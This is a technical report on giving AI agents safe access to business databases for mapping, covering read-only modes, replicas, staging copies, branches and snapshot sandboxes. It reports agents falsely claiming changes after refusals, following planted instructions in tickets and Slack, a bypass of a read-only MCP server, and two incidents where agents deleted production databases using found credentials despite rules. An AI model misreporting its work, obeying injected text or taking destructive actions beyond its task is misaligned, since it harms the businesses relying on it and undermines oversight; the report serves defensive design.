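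In PostgreSQL, a transaction is a group of commands that the database applies together or not at all. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects commands that insert, update or delete rows in permanent tables, or that change the structure or permissions of tables, according to its *SET TRANSACTION* documentation. Because the database checks commands as it executes them, a query such as `SELECT close_old_orders()` would fail as soon as the stored function tried to update an order. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a program that turns questions into database queries and switches every connection to read-only mode as soon as the connection opens.

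A database session can be read-only by default, but a command can override that default for a single transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reports that researchers could bypass the read-only restriction in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which relied only on a read-only transaction. The researchers recommend also using a database account with restricted rights. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, uses this safeguard in its own MCP server, which in read-only mode runs every query as a database user that can only read. Supabase still advises customers not to connect the server to production, and to use read-only mode if they have to.

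Some actions also do harm without changing a row. PostgreSQL has built-in functions that cut off another user's connection or turn a standby server into the main one, and a read-only transaction does not block them if the account has permission to call them. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter mode that blocks these functions, links to other databases, and any function that customers have written in a procedural language. Its "locked" setting stays on until the session ends. Google names MCP tools as one use for this mode. Harmless reports that use a custom function also fail until an administrator allows that function.

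An ordinary refusal is easy to recognize because the database returns an error that names the command and the read-only transaction. But cutting a connection changes no rows, so comparing the tables before and after would not reveal it, and the user who lost the connection may be the first to notice.

### A read replica

A read replica is a second database server that continuously copies changes from the main server, called the primary, and doesn't let its own users make changes. On a PostgreSQL replica, a session can't turn off read-only mode. It can't even create a temporary table, lock a row for editing or take the next number from a counter, according to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby*. The agent's queries also run on a different machine from the dispatchers' work.

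An agent connected to a replica can still write in two ways. It can call functions that contact another database or act outside the database. And if the primary fails and the replica takes over, the agent's session stays connected and can start writing to what is now the live database. The agent's account should therefore also have only read rights. An administrator has to set those rights on the primary, because the replica refuses commands that change permissions.

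The copy lags slightly behind, so an agent may not see a record that somebody has just saved. Long queries can also fail. If the primary clears away old versions of rows that a query on the replica is still reading, the replica waits for a set time and then cancels the query. Microsoft's *Canceling statement due to conflict with recovery* covers this error for its cloud databases. The same query may succeed on a second attempt, so an agent should not record the table as unreadable. An administrator can make the primary keep old rows for longer, but reading the replica can then affect production by making the primary's tables take up more space.

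The replica's main drawback for mapping is that it has tables but no screens. An agent can find a column named STATUS there, but not the menu where a dispatcher changes it. Connecting a second copy of the application to the replica would probably fail, because business applications tend to write to the database whenever a user logs in. The utility could give the agent a restricted role for viewing the screens and have it run its larger queries on the replica.

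### What agents report after a refusal

Blocking every write protects the records, but the agent can still misreport them. In October 2026, Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Each task contained something that could lead the model astray, such as a refused change, a confidential field next to the answer, or a false comment planted in a ticket. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one and decided whether it contained a violation. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation.

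| Violation | Runs | Models with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | 19 |
| Followed planted text | 266 | 19 |
| Sent sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | 18 |
| Made a promise that no record supports | 93 | 19 |
| Acted, or tried to act, against a stated policy | 13 | 5 |
| Refused a legitimate request | 7 | 4 |

In a typical false claim, the gateway rejected a change and the model then told someone it had made the change. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy in a support ticket and inform the clinic. In 10 of 57 runs, the model told the clinic that the record was up to date after the gateway had rejected the correction. The researchers did not count cases where a model sent the message together with the attempted change, before it could know about the rejection.

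Gemini 4 Argon, Nova Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest violation rates, at 22 to 24% of their answered runs, and Kimi K3 had the highest, at 55%. Despite similar violation rates, GPT-6 Astra completed 88 of its 123 runs correctly and Nova Pro only 30 of 122, mostly because Nova Pro declined tasks or gave wrong answers that broke no rule.

The researchers designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the 40% is not an error rate for ordinary work. None of the tasks was to map a system. The grading also involved some discretion. A change in the rules raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%, and for most flagged runs only one person made the decision. Still, all 19 models, including the most capable ones, made at least one false claim, and in most tasks the gateway had returned a plain message that nothing had changed.

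A map consists almost entirely of such claims, for example that saving a new priority works or that approval does not affect purchasing. A false entry does not change the utility's data, so nobody will find it by looking for damaged records. It causes harm months later, when another agent relies on the map to do real work. Sadon and colleagues advise companies to treat "done" as a claim and to log every tool result outside the model. For a map, this means someone should be able to trace each entry to a logged call and its reply.

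Software can check whether an agent has read the sources it cites. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a database agent in which every claim in a report must cite a completed read or a saved description of the database's structure. The software compares each citation with its own log and rejects any that don't match. This rule was also a substantial cause of failed runs with small models. A valid citation proves that the agent read the source, but the agent may still have misunderstood it.

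### What a read-only map can contain

Read-only access works well for whatever the system stores about itself. The agent can list tables, columns, permitted values and the links between records. Supabase's server has tools for listing tables, past changes to their structure, and logs. If its role allows it, the agent can also read status lists, message templates, escalations, workflow definitions and scripts. In Maximo, these would show that an approval sends the contractor an e-mail.

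An agent can replace some experiments by reading past records. Suppose the utility's database holds 1,300 approved work orders that included a part for direct purchase, 1,000 from the northern site and 300 from the southern one. The agent compares the time stamps and finds that a purchase requisition appeared within two minutes of approval in 960 of the northern cases and in none of the southern ones. Without approving anything, it can record that approval very probably triggers a purchase in the north and that the southern site works differently. The time stamps can't rule out that a quick clerk in the north creates the requisitions by hand, but the field that records who created each requisition might show whether this is the case.

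Some facts are visible only in production. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes deadlocks, in which transactions block each other, that appeared only under the live system's load. The sandbox ran an older version of the software. The paper proposes a read-only interface that would let an agent see current locks, running queries and the affected rows without receiving database credentials.

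The agent can't observe anything that happens only when somebody tries to save. This includes many validation errors, the values the system fills in on a new record, and the effects of rules in connected systems or in code that the agent may not read. Labels are a poor substitute for observing this behavior, as the misleading "sales order required" setting in ERPNext showed.

The restricted account can also make the map inaccurate. If the agent enters an invalid date and presses save, the system may reject the change for lack of permission before it checks the date. The agent might then record that nobody can edit the field. The application may also hide buttons from users who can't use them, so the agent won't know those buttons exist. An entry based on a refusal should name the account used, and the map should mark the effect of saving as unknown until somebody tests it elsewhere.

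### Harms that remain

An account that can read every business rule can usually read a lot of personal data too. Maximo lets administrators hide records and fields through data restrictions. According to IBM, these restrictions, unlike privileges, add up when groups combine, so adding a group can hide more data from the agent. An agent also needs few real records to learn what a column means, and for many columns the name and type would be enough. The program in *SQL Query Engine* shows its language model three rows by default when the model evaluates a result.

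The map can expose confidential data. In the Era benchmark, 12 of the 19 models disclosed to a customer a confidential score for the risk that the customer would not renew its contract. An exploring agent doesn't answer customers, but colleagues will read its map, and some may not be allowed to see the underlying records. Examples in the map should therefore use invented values.

Planted instructions can manipulate an agent even if it has read-only access, because the agent only has to read them. Supabase gives the example of a support ticket in which a customer hides an instruction to fetch sensitive data and post it as a reply. Read-only access to the ticket system would block the reply but wouldn't stop the agent from sending the data through an e-mail tool or a web request. An agent exploring production should have no such way to send data out.

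Planted text can also make the map wrong. Sadon and colleagues placed messages in the company's Slack channels claiming that a support ticket recorded as solved in Zendesk was open again. Sixteen of the 19 models reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. On the utility's system, a comment on an old work order might claim that closed orders reopen automatically after a day. The agent should check such a comment against the workflow definition and report any conflict.

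Heavy queries are easier to contain. *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows by default, which protects the program's memory, but the database may still have to sort millions of rows to find those 50. A time limit on each query caps that work, and a replica keeps most of it off the database the dispatchers use. An agent that explores through the screens or the API puts its load on the live application, so the gateway should also limit the agent's requests per minute.

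## Exploring a staging copy

An agent can find out what a save does only by saving something, and in a staging copy it can do this to records that nobody relies on. It could approve the water utility's pump order there, wait for the purchase requisition and then close the order for good, without any storeroom reserving parts. The copy has to behave like production for the agent's map to be accurate, but it also has to be unable to reach anyone outside for the trials to be safe. These requirements conflict because much of what business systems do is send things to other systems.

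### Choosing how much to copy

A full copy contains the configuration (screens, fields, rules and settings) and all the records. A partial copy contains the configuration and a selection of records, and the smallest kind contains the configuration alone. Salesforce, which calls its staging copies sandboxes, offered four types in 2025:

| Type | What it copies | Data storage | Shortest time between refreshes |
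|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Configuration | 200 MB | 1 day |
| Developer Pro | Configuration | 1 GB | 1 day |
| Partial Copy | Configuration and some records | 5 GB | 5 days |
| Full | Configuration and all records | Same as production | 29 days |

A full copy includes the rare records that trigger unusual rules, but it also includes everyone's personal data. Salesforce lets customers refresh a full copy only about once a month. A configuration-only copy holds little personal data beyond the user accounts. The agent can fill it with invented customers and pumps, which is enough to learn the screens, the required fields and most of the error messages.

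A partial copy can mislead because it looks complete. Salesforce's version takes at most 10,000 records of each selected type. If the utility had 400,000 work orders, a random sample of that size would contain one in 40. Suppose a special approval rule applies only to jobs at chlorine stores, and there have been 40 such jobs. The sample would contain one of them on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. A deliberate selection is better, with at least one record for each combination of site, status and order type that occurs. An agent with read-only access to production can list these combinations.

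ServiceNow's cloning tool copies one instance over another and lets administrators exclude tables. Logs and attachments are likely exclusions because they take up a lot of space. If administrators exclude attachments, the agent will find the attachments tab empty on every work order. It should record in its map that the copy lacks attachments, not that the business doesn't use them.

### Masking personal data

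Masking means replacing personal and confidential data with invented values. Even an isolated copy needs it, because the agent still passes what it reads to the language model. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang et al., 2026) treats containing an agent's changes and controlling where data flows as separate problems, and a copy solves only the first. One of its examples shows why removing names may not be enough. An agent asks for a department's total travel expenses, and then for the same total without one employee. Both answers are totals, but subtracting one from the other gives that employee's expenses.

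Careless masking can also make the map wrong. If the same contractor becomes "Alder Ltd" on the work order and "Birch Ltd" on the invoice, the agent will see two firms and miss the link between the records. A masked phone number with too few digits may fail validation when the agent saves the record, and the agent may then blame the field it just edited. Amounts need particular care. If purchase orders above $10,000 need a second signature, masking that changes $9,500 to $11,000 creates an order that appears to have skipped a required approval.

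Names also appear where column rules can't find them, such as in a technician's note that a named customer keeps a spare key under a flowerpot. The utility could replace all long text fields with invented notes and leave out scanned documents. Before giving the agent access, somebody should search the masked copy for a few hundred real names from production. Any match that isn't also a common word or street name means the masking missed a field.

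### Mail, payments, integrations and scheduled jobs

A copied database contains production's settings, including the addresses and passwords for mail servers and suppliers' systems, along with any messages still waiting to be sent. When the application starts on that database, it may continue production's work, for instance by sending the waiting emails a second time. The first start should therefore happen on a network that blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list. This also blocks connections that nobody anticipated. *Agentic Data Environments* describes how a single web request can start background jobs, call outside services, write files and change the database.

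With the block in place, the administrators can decide how to handle each kind of outgoing traffic. For e-mail, they can use a mail catcher, a server that accepts and stores messages without delivering them, so the agent can read what would have gone out and to whom. If they turned mail off instead, the agent wouldn't learn that approving a work order notifies the contractor. New and refreshed Salesforce sandboxes send only system messages, such as password resets, and Salesforce adds ".invalid" to users' e-mail addresses. But it doesn't alter the addresses in customers' contact records, so an administrator who turns mail back on to test a notification could write to real customers.

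Payment companies often offer test accounts that accept made-up card numbers and move no money. For other integrations, the utility can replace the supplier's system with a stand-in. This is a small program, placed at the address the copy uses to contact the supplier, that records each request and returns a plausible reply. The recorded requests are useful for the map because they show exactly which data leaves the system when somebody presses a button.

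Scheduled jobs are harder to handle. Administrators can stop all of them on a Maximo server by setting the property `mxe.crontask.donotrun` to `ALL`, and SAP supplies a report called BTCTRNS1 that suspends waiting jobs. But stopping every job in Maximo would also stop the task that creates purchase requisitions. The agent would never see a requisition, however long it waited, and would wrongly record that approval does not affect purchasing. It is better to keep the jobs stopped when the copy first starts, redirect everything they send, and then switch them back on one at a time. The agent also needs to know how often each job runs, or be able to start it on demand.

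Before the agent starts, a person should test the setup by triggering one e-mail, one payment and one data export. The e-mail should arrive in the mail catcher, the payment in the test account and the export in the stand-in. The person should also check the network log for other connections the copy tried to open. Any unexplained attempt points to an integration missing from the list.

### Credentials and labels

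The copy and the agent both need their own credentials. Application databases often store keys for outside services, and an agent allowed to press every button could open the page that lists them. The administrators should replace these keys with ones that work only for the test accounts and stand-ins. They should also change the passwords of the copied user accounts, because if the old passwords still worked, an agent that followed a wrong link to production could log in there. The agent's computer should hold no production credentials in its files, settings or browser. To check the copied accounts, the administrators can try to log in to production with each one and confirm that every attempt fails.

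A different name, a coloured banner and a distinct web address help people tell the copy from production. They help an agent less, because it may work through an API that shows no banner, and because copied content can link to production. For example, an e-mail template in the copy may still contain production's address, so an agent that opens a link in an intercepted e-mail arrives at production's login page.

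Software can make the check instead. The utility could create a record that exists only in the copy, such as an asset named STAGING-ONLY, and have the program that starts the agent look for it before every session. If the record is missing, the session doesn't start. Refreshing the copy from production would also delete the record, so the agent couldn't resume until somebody had prepared the new copy and put the record back.

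### Running the exploration and refreshing the copy

An agent that is allowed to press every control uses up records as it explores. To try the 80 or so irreversible controls in the utility's system, it needs at least 80 disposable work orders, and more if it tries the same control on orders in different statuses. It should create its own test orders with a recognizable prefix and use a new one for each irreversible trial. It should leave the final statuses until last, because it can't learn anything else from an order after closing it.

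The agent should test system-wide settings at the end, or record each setting's old value before testing it and restore that value straight afterwards. If the agent switches on a rule that every invoice needs a sales order and leaves it on, the results of every later invoice trial won't hold for production.

A refresh replaces the copy with a new one made from current production data. This removes the agent's changes, but it can also undo the preparation by restoring real names, production's mail server and old passwords. ServiceNow administrators can list data to preserve on the target and add scripts that run after cloning. With any product, a script should mask the data, redirect email and change the passwords before anybody gets access, because a person who repeats these steps by hand will eventually miss one.

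Refreshing is also slow. If the agent damages a full Salesforce copy on the first day, the utility may have to wait four weeks for a new one. The database, at least, can be returned to a clean state much faster.

### Database branches

A branch is a separate, writable version of a database that starts out identical to its parent. A conventional copy of a 500-gigabyte database takes up another 500 gigabytes, but a copy-on-write branch stores almost nothing at first because it reads from the parent's storage. When the agent changes a record, the system writes a new version of the affected block for the branch, and the parent keeps the old one. An agent that changes a few hundred records therefore adds a few megabytes, and deleting the branch discards all its changes to the data at once.

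*BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares how products branch a database. Neon, a hosting service for PostgreSQL databases, logs every change, marks where a branch begins, and rebuilds older data from the log when a query needs it. Xata and TigerData share blocks of disk storage between branches, below the level of the database software. Dolt works like the version-control program Git and stores data in a tree whose versions share their unchanged parts, which lets it list the differences between two branches efficiently. An exploring agent could create a branch, press "approve", and get a list of the rows that changed.

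PostgreSQL can also undo changes by rolling back a transaction, which takes almost no time. But a transaction can't keep several alternatives open at once, and it ends with the connection. It also does little for an agent that works through the application's screens, because business applications usually commit the transaction when the user presses save.

Agents seem to use branches far more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people. The paper gives these figures in one sentence, without stating the period, the number of users or whether the comparison is per user, so they are too vague to use for sizing a system.

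BranchBench measures how well existing products handle a program that repeatedly creates a branch, changes data or table structure in it, runs queries to judge the result, and sometimes deletes the branch. Ang and colleagues set up five versions of this cycle to resemble different kinds of work and gave each two hours. The table shows how many steps the two most capable products completed.

| Workload | Steps required | Neon | Dolt |
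|---|---|---|---|
| Developing software | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Reproducing a fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning data | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulating many outcomes | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

No product finished all five workloads. Neon runs a separate computing instance for each branch, and its service allowed at most 20 live branches at a time, so further requests failed. Dolt had no such limit, but its queries slowed down as branches and changes accumulated, and in the simulation it had not shut down properly when time ran out. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. Part of Neon's delay came from the network, because Ang and colleagues used it as a hosted service but ran Dolt on their own server. TigerData finished only the fault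 reproduction. Xata finished nothing, partly because the company cut off the researchers' access during the tests.

These results are less discouraging for mapping than they look, because most of the failures came from keeping many branches at once, and an agent that tests one control at a time needs only one. The most similar workload is fault reproduction, which both products completed, although it had only ten steps. In the researchers' example, the agent has to find which of 1,000 transactions made a check fail. It branches from a state known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and runs the check. If the check fails, it discards the branch and tries the first 250. Each trial halves the range, so about ten branches are enough. The utility could use the same method to find which of an agent's 1,000 recorded changes broke the scheduling screen.

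Speed would still limit how often the agent can branch. According to *Agentic Data Environments*, many of the tested products took seconds or minutes to create a branch. Creating one for each of the utility's 8,000 controls would add about 11 hours to the exploration at five seconds per branch, or more than five days at a minute per branch. The agent could save most of this time by branching only before actions that the documentation describes as hard to undo.

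A database branch does not copy the application, its integrations or its files. If the agent approves a work order in a branch and the application e-mails the contractor, deleting the branch doesn't recall the e-mail. If the agent deletes an attachment that the application keeps in a shared folder, the file disappears for every branch. The application may also hold data in memory, so if the agent changes the list of permitted statuses and then switches back to the parent branch, the screens may still show the changed list until somebody restarts the application. *Agentic Data Environments* calls database branching "necessary but not sufficient" for these reasons, and proposes saving the state of programs and files together with the database, much as a snapshot of a whole machine does. For outside services, it suggests simulated replacements or interfaces that offer several versions of the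 service's state. A company that uses branches for mapping therefore still needs the mail catcher and the stand-ins.

### PocketOS: from staging to production in one request

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It had a staging environment, which the Replit application described by Fortune lacked. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent working in that environment deleted the production database anyway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gave this account the next day:

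1. During a routine task in staging, the agent found that some credentials did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at the hosting company Railway.
2. It looked for a token, a key that authorizes requests to Railway's API, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
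3. It sent a single request to delete the volume. Railway's API asked for no confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume. Both were gone within nine seconds.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

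Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that it came back apparently in full. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the recovery and the main facts. It adds that Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups even for customers who haven't set up any backups, but it doesn't state outright that the recovered data came from those. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the API carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and extended it to backups.

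Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they cannot be limited to particular operations or environments, and that nothing warned PocketOS how much its token could do. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS had a token that covered its whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project and one environment, Abdelwahab writes, but the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. Both agree that a token made for managing domains could delete the production database.

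When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation is no more reliable than the Replit agent's, but a hurried person might make the same guess. "Staging" was a label inside the same Railway account, behind the same API. The agent deleted the volume despite having been given written rules against destructive commands.

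Several of the preparations for a staging copy would have stopped it. On a computer without production credentials, the agent would have found no useful token. A network block would have stopped its request to Railway's management API. A separate hosting account for staging would have made the token useless even if the agent had managed to send it. Railway now directs agents to its MCP server, where users choose which projects an agent may reach and tokens expire quickly. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can be true only of an agent confined to the server. The PocketOS agent called the API directly with a token it had found on disk.

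### Production mistaken for a test database

In July 2026, a developer lost a production database because an agent gave the database's address to a tool meant for disposable databases. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and reproduces the opening of the developer's Reddit post, in which the developer complains that Claude wiped the entire database within ten minutes of the first try. The PostgreSQL database, hosted by Supabase, held the data for a personal website that compared software tools.

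*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account. Its title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages this structure through migrations, saved scripts that each make one change, such as adding a table. To work out what a set of migrations produces, Prisma can empty a "shadow" database and run them all there. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

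Prisma's reset emptied all 22 tables in the database, as it was designed to do. The deleted data included the users, the reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The command's name sounds harmless because "diff" ordinarily means listing differences. The harm came from one of its settings, so a gateway that sorted commands by name would probably have let it pass. Giving the agent a read-only account on production, or keeping production's address out of its reach, would have prevented the harm. A company whose agents need to reset databases can have the reset script check for a marker like the STAGING-ONLY record and exit without emptying the database if the marker is missing.

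### When the copy differs from production

The same incident shows how a copy can be wrong. Two of the 22 tables, which held blog posts and API keys, did not come back even as empty tables, because the project's outdated migrations folder had never included them. A staging copy built from that folder would have had no blog. An agent exploring the copy would have left the blog out of its map, and no error message would have revealed the omission.

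Such differences, known as drift, can arise when someone changes a workflow in production after the copy is made, when the copy runs a newer version because administrators try updates there first, or when another team leaves a half-finished rule in the copy. Preparing the copy also adds differences, since stopped jobs produce no requisitions and a stand-in for the supplier never rejects an order or takes a day to answer. The map should therefore note which replies came from a stand-in.

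A company can detect drift by comparing the two systems' configurations. The utility can export the software version, tables, columns, permitted values, business rules, workflow definitions and settings from both, using read-only access on production, and have a program list the differences. Some differences are intended, such as the mail server's address. If the utility keeps a list of these, any other difference is drift, and somebody can decide whether to correct the copy or mark the affected entries in the map.

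Comparing how the copy and production behave may reveal differences that comparing their configurations won't, such as those in a connected system or in code that the account can't read. Suppose the agent approves ten test orders in the copy for a northern site and ten for a southern one, and a purchase requisition follows every time. In production's history, requisitions followed nearly all approvals at the northern site, which is consistent with the trials, but none at the southern site. Production must therefore treat the southern site differently in some way that the copy doesn't reproduce, so the agent should not add its result for that site to the map.

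An accurate map can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues found that giving a model hints, such as which column held the relevant data, reduced the average number of database queries per attempt from 12.7 to 10.4. But they warn that if an agent's notes list three tables with sales data and the company then adds more, a later agent that relies on the notes will leave out some of the sales. Liu and colleagues also discuss letting agents correct the notes when they find an error, but this doesn't help an agent that relies on an outdated entry before it is corrected. The utility could easily repeat the configuration comparison every night and mark as untested every entry that depends on something that has changed. Once a refresh has brought the changes into the copy, the agent would need to repeat only the trials for those entries.

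## Exploring in a sandbox that can be reset

Once an agent closes a work order in a staging copy, it can't practice closing that order again, and deleting a database branch restores only the database. An agent can undo much more if the whole system runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. According to VMware, whose products run such machines, a snapshot can capture a machine's settings, disk and memory. Restoring it brings back the records, the files, the open screen and any half-completed form, so the agent could close the same work order repeatedly.

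### Click, compare, restore

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfraMind*, used snapshots to let an agent try the controls in data-center management software, which operators use to monitor and control servers, power and cooling. The icons in such software often have meanings that a general-purpose model can't guess, and desktop screens have no web addresses to show the agent where it is. The breadth-first version of the algorithm has these steps:

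1. Put the starting screen in a queue, and start an empty list of explored screens.
2. Take the first screen from the queue. Skip it if it is already on the list. Otherwise, add it to the list and save a snapshot of the virtual machine.
3. Click one control and observe the screen that follows.
4. Have a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, compare the screens before and after the click and describe what the control does.
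5. Record both screens, the click and the description. If the new screen is not on the list, add it to the end of the queue.
6. Restore the snapshot, then repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next control on the same screen.
7. When the screen has no untried controls left, go back to step 2, and stop when the queue is empty.

Breadth-first order covers every screen one click from the start before any screen two clicks away, so it gives a broad map even if time runs out. The depth-first version also tries every control on a screen before leaving it, but then continues with the screen it found last, so it reaches deeply nested forms sooner. As published, the depth-first version records a click only if the click leads to an unexplored screen. Its map would omit a save button that leaves the user on the same screen, so the breadth-first rule of recording every click is better for business software.

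The published steps leave out how the machine reaches a queued screen. After the last click on the home page, step 6 returns the machine to the home page, so the work-order screen is no longer open when step 2 should save it. An implementation has to either save each new screen when it first appears or store the clicks that lead to it and repeat them.

Comparing screens also misses delayed effects. If the agent approves the pump order and immediately restores the snapshot, it never sees the purchase requisition that follows. To see it, the agent would have to wait before restoring the snapshot and check the purchasing screen or the database.

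### What InfraMind builds

The clicks produce a collection of captioned icons, which Lin and colleagues used to further train a captioning model and, later, to look up icons by visual similarity. The clicks also produce a graph of screens, each with a text description and a numerical summary of its image. The agent can use this graph to work out where it is and resume an interrupted task.

In a second stage, the agent makes up representative tasks and attempts them in the virtual machine. It stores the successful attempts in action-flow trees, which start at a shared home page and branch into sequences of actions that end in completed goals. Given a new task, it retrieves the most relevant branch and follows the shortest path that worked before. This stage also covers multi-step forms and confirmation dialogs, which the agent can't explore properly with single clicks.

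A small model can use this stored knowledge without an internet connection, which matters in data centers that keep their management systems offline. But captions, paths and screens are only part of the map a business needs, and InfraMind has no dedicated place for field names, permitted values or pitfalls.

InfraMind also avoids some controls, even though it can restore the virtual machine. It compares the image of each control on the screen with a list of controls that can trigger dangerous or irreversible actions, and skips any that look similar. Lin and colleagues give power switches and removing servers as examples of risky operations, and these can affect equipment outside the virtual machine.

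Because the agent skips the listed controls, its map has gaps where a mistake would do the most harm. Matching controls by appearance can also make the agent skip a harmless button that resembles a listed one, or click an ordinary "OK" that triggers a dangerous action. If the sandbox has no connection to real equipment, the list can be much shorter, and the agent can learn what the dangerous controls do to the records.

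### Results on two platforms

Lin and colleagues tested InfraMind on OpenDCIM, an open-source platform, and EcoStruxure IT, a commercial one from Schneider Electric. They wrote ten tasks for each platform, from checking for alerts to adding a server to a rack, and ran every task three times. An agent failed a task if it did not finish within 20 steps, and people judged whether the final state was correct. The other three agents in the table are general-purpose and lack InfraMind's stored knowledge.

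| Agent and model | Success on OpenDCIM | Success on EcoStruxure IT |
|---|---|---|
| InfraMind, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| InfraMind, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Agent S2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| OmniTool, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The researchers removed parts of InfraMind one after the other on OpenDCIM to find out which ones helped. Without planning, the larger model's success rate fell from 83.3% to 50.0%. When they also removed exploration, it fell to 36.7%. The smaller model's rate fell from 80.0% to 40.0% and then to 23.3%.

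For the larger model, exploration alone added four successes in 30 runs, and planning added another ten. Planning relies on the paths from the second stage, so practising whole tasks probably helped more than clicking each control once. Some of the gain may also come from the planning module being able to change its plan during a task.

The sample is small. One task accounts for ten percentage points, and three runs of the same task are not independent. The models are also old, and a current one would presumably understand more of the icons without preparation. Lin and colleagues don't report how long the exploration took or what share of the controls it reached, so we can't tell from their results how long it would take to map every control.

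More recent work suggests that exploration still helps with unfamiliar software. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explored scientific and office programs from saved snapshots and used the successful runs as training examples. Training on them raised the model Qwen3.5-27B's score on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, from 5.9% to 64.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had collected the examples, scored 42.6%. With 20,000 examples each, training on branching exploration gave 41.4%, compared with 30.7% for separate start-to-finish runs. These scores also reflect commands and tutorials specific to each program, and the researchers didn't test business systems.

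When the explorer had no documentation for two of the programs, 76% of its paths reached the 16-step limit without completing anything. An agent should therefore read a program's documentation before exploring it.

### The time for 8,000 clicks

If each click in the water utility's system takes 30 seconds, including the comparison and the restore, trying all 8,000 controls would take about 67 hours, three times as long as the 22 hours for clicking alone.

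Restoring a small machine is much faster than this assumes. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for coding agents' sandboxes. Three systems that save whole virtual machines averaged 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.4 to 2.6 seconds to restore one. Restoring by recopying the files and repeating the earlier actions took 14 seconds. The researchers' own system, also called DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot and restores in about two milliseconds. At ten seconds per click and three seconds per restore, the utility would need about 29 hours.

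But a machine that holds a business application and its database has far more memory to save. Dong and colleagues cite a figure of about four seconds per gigabyte from E2B, a company that offers sandboxes for agents. At that rate, a 16-gigabyte machine would take about a minute to save. Saving a snapshot for each of the 200 screens would add about three and a half hours, and storing every memory image in full would take more than three terabytes.

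OS-Wizard reduces storage by saving snapshots of only the most promising screens, about a fifth of the candidates it scores. It favours screens near the start and screens that appear after a large visible change. To return to any other screen, it restores the nearest snapshot on the path and repeats the remaining actions. It compares each result with the original screenshot and tries a failed step up to ten times. Without snapshots, returning to a screen took an average of 15.7 repeated actions. Snapshots alone reduced this only to 14.2. The average fell to 2.7 when OS-Wizard also followed each deep path to its end without going back partway.

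The utility can't copy this method directly, because an agent that tries 40 controls on a screen has to return to that screen 40 times. If the average screen is three clicks from the home page, at ten seconds per click, repeating the path before every trial adds 67 hours. A better method is to follow the path once, save a temporary snapshot of the screen, try all its controls from there and then delete the snapshot. Following the paths then adds less than two hours, and the utility stores snapshots of only the home page and the current screen.

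Skipping repetition saves the most time. A large shop such as Amazon has billions of item pages, and *ActionEngine* (2026) points out that a graph with a separate entry for each would be unmanageable. *GUITAR* (2026) uses a language model to merge pages that have the same function but different content. The explorer in *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) uses a model to give each screen a stable name. A program then runs exact checks for an earlier screen with the same name and a matching image or structure. If the screen is still loading, the model has the explorer wait longer and look again, so that the loading page doesn't get its own entry.

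The table shows what such rules could save if 12 of the 40 controls on every screen belong to a shared menu, 50 of the 200 screens repeat others, and 8 of the remaining controls on each screen are links to similar rows in a list.

| What the agent tries | Clicks | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every control on every screen | 8,000 | 67 hours |
| The shared menu only once | 5,612 | 47 hours |
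| Each repeated screen only once | 4,212 | 35 hours |
| One of the eight similar links | 3,162 | 26 hours |

Four identical sandboxes working in parallel could finish in less than seven hours.

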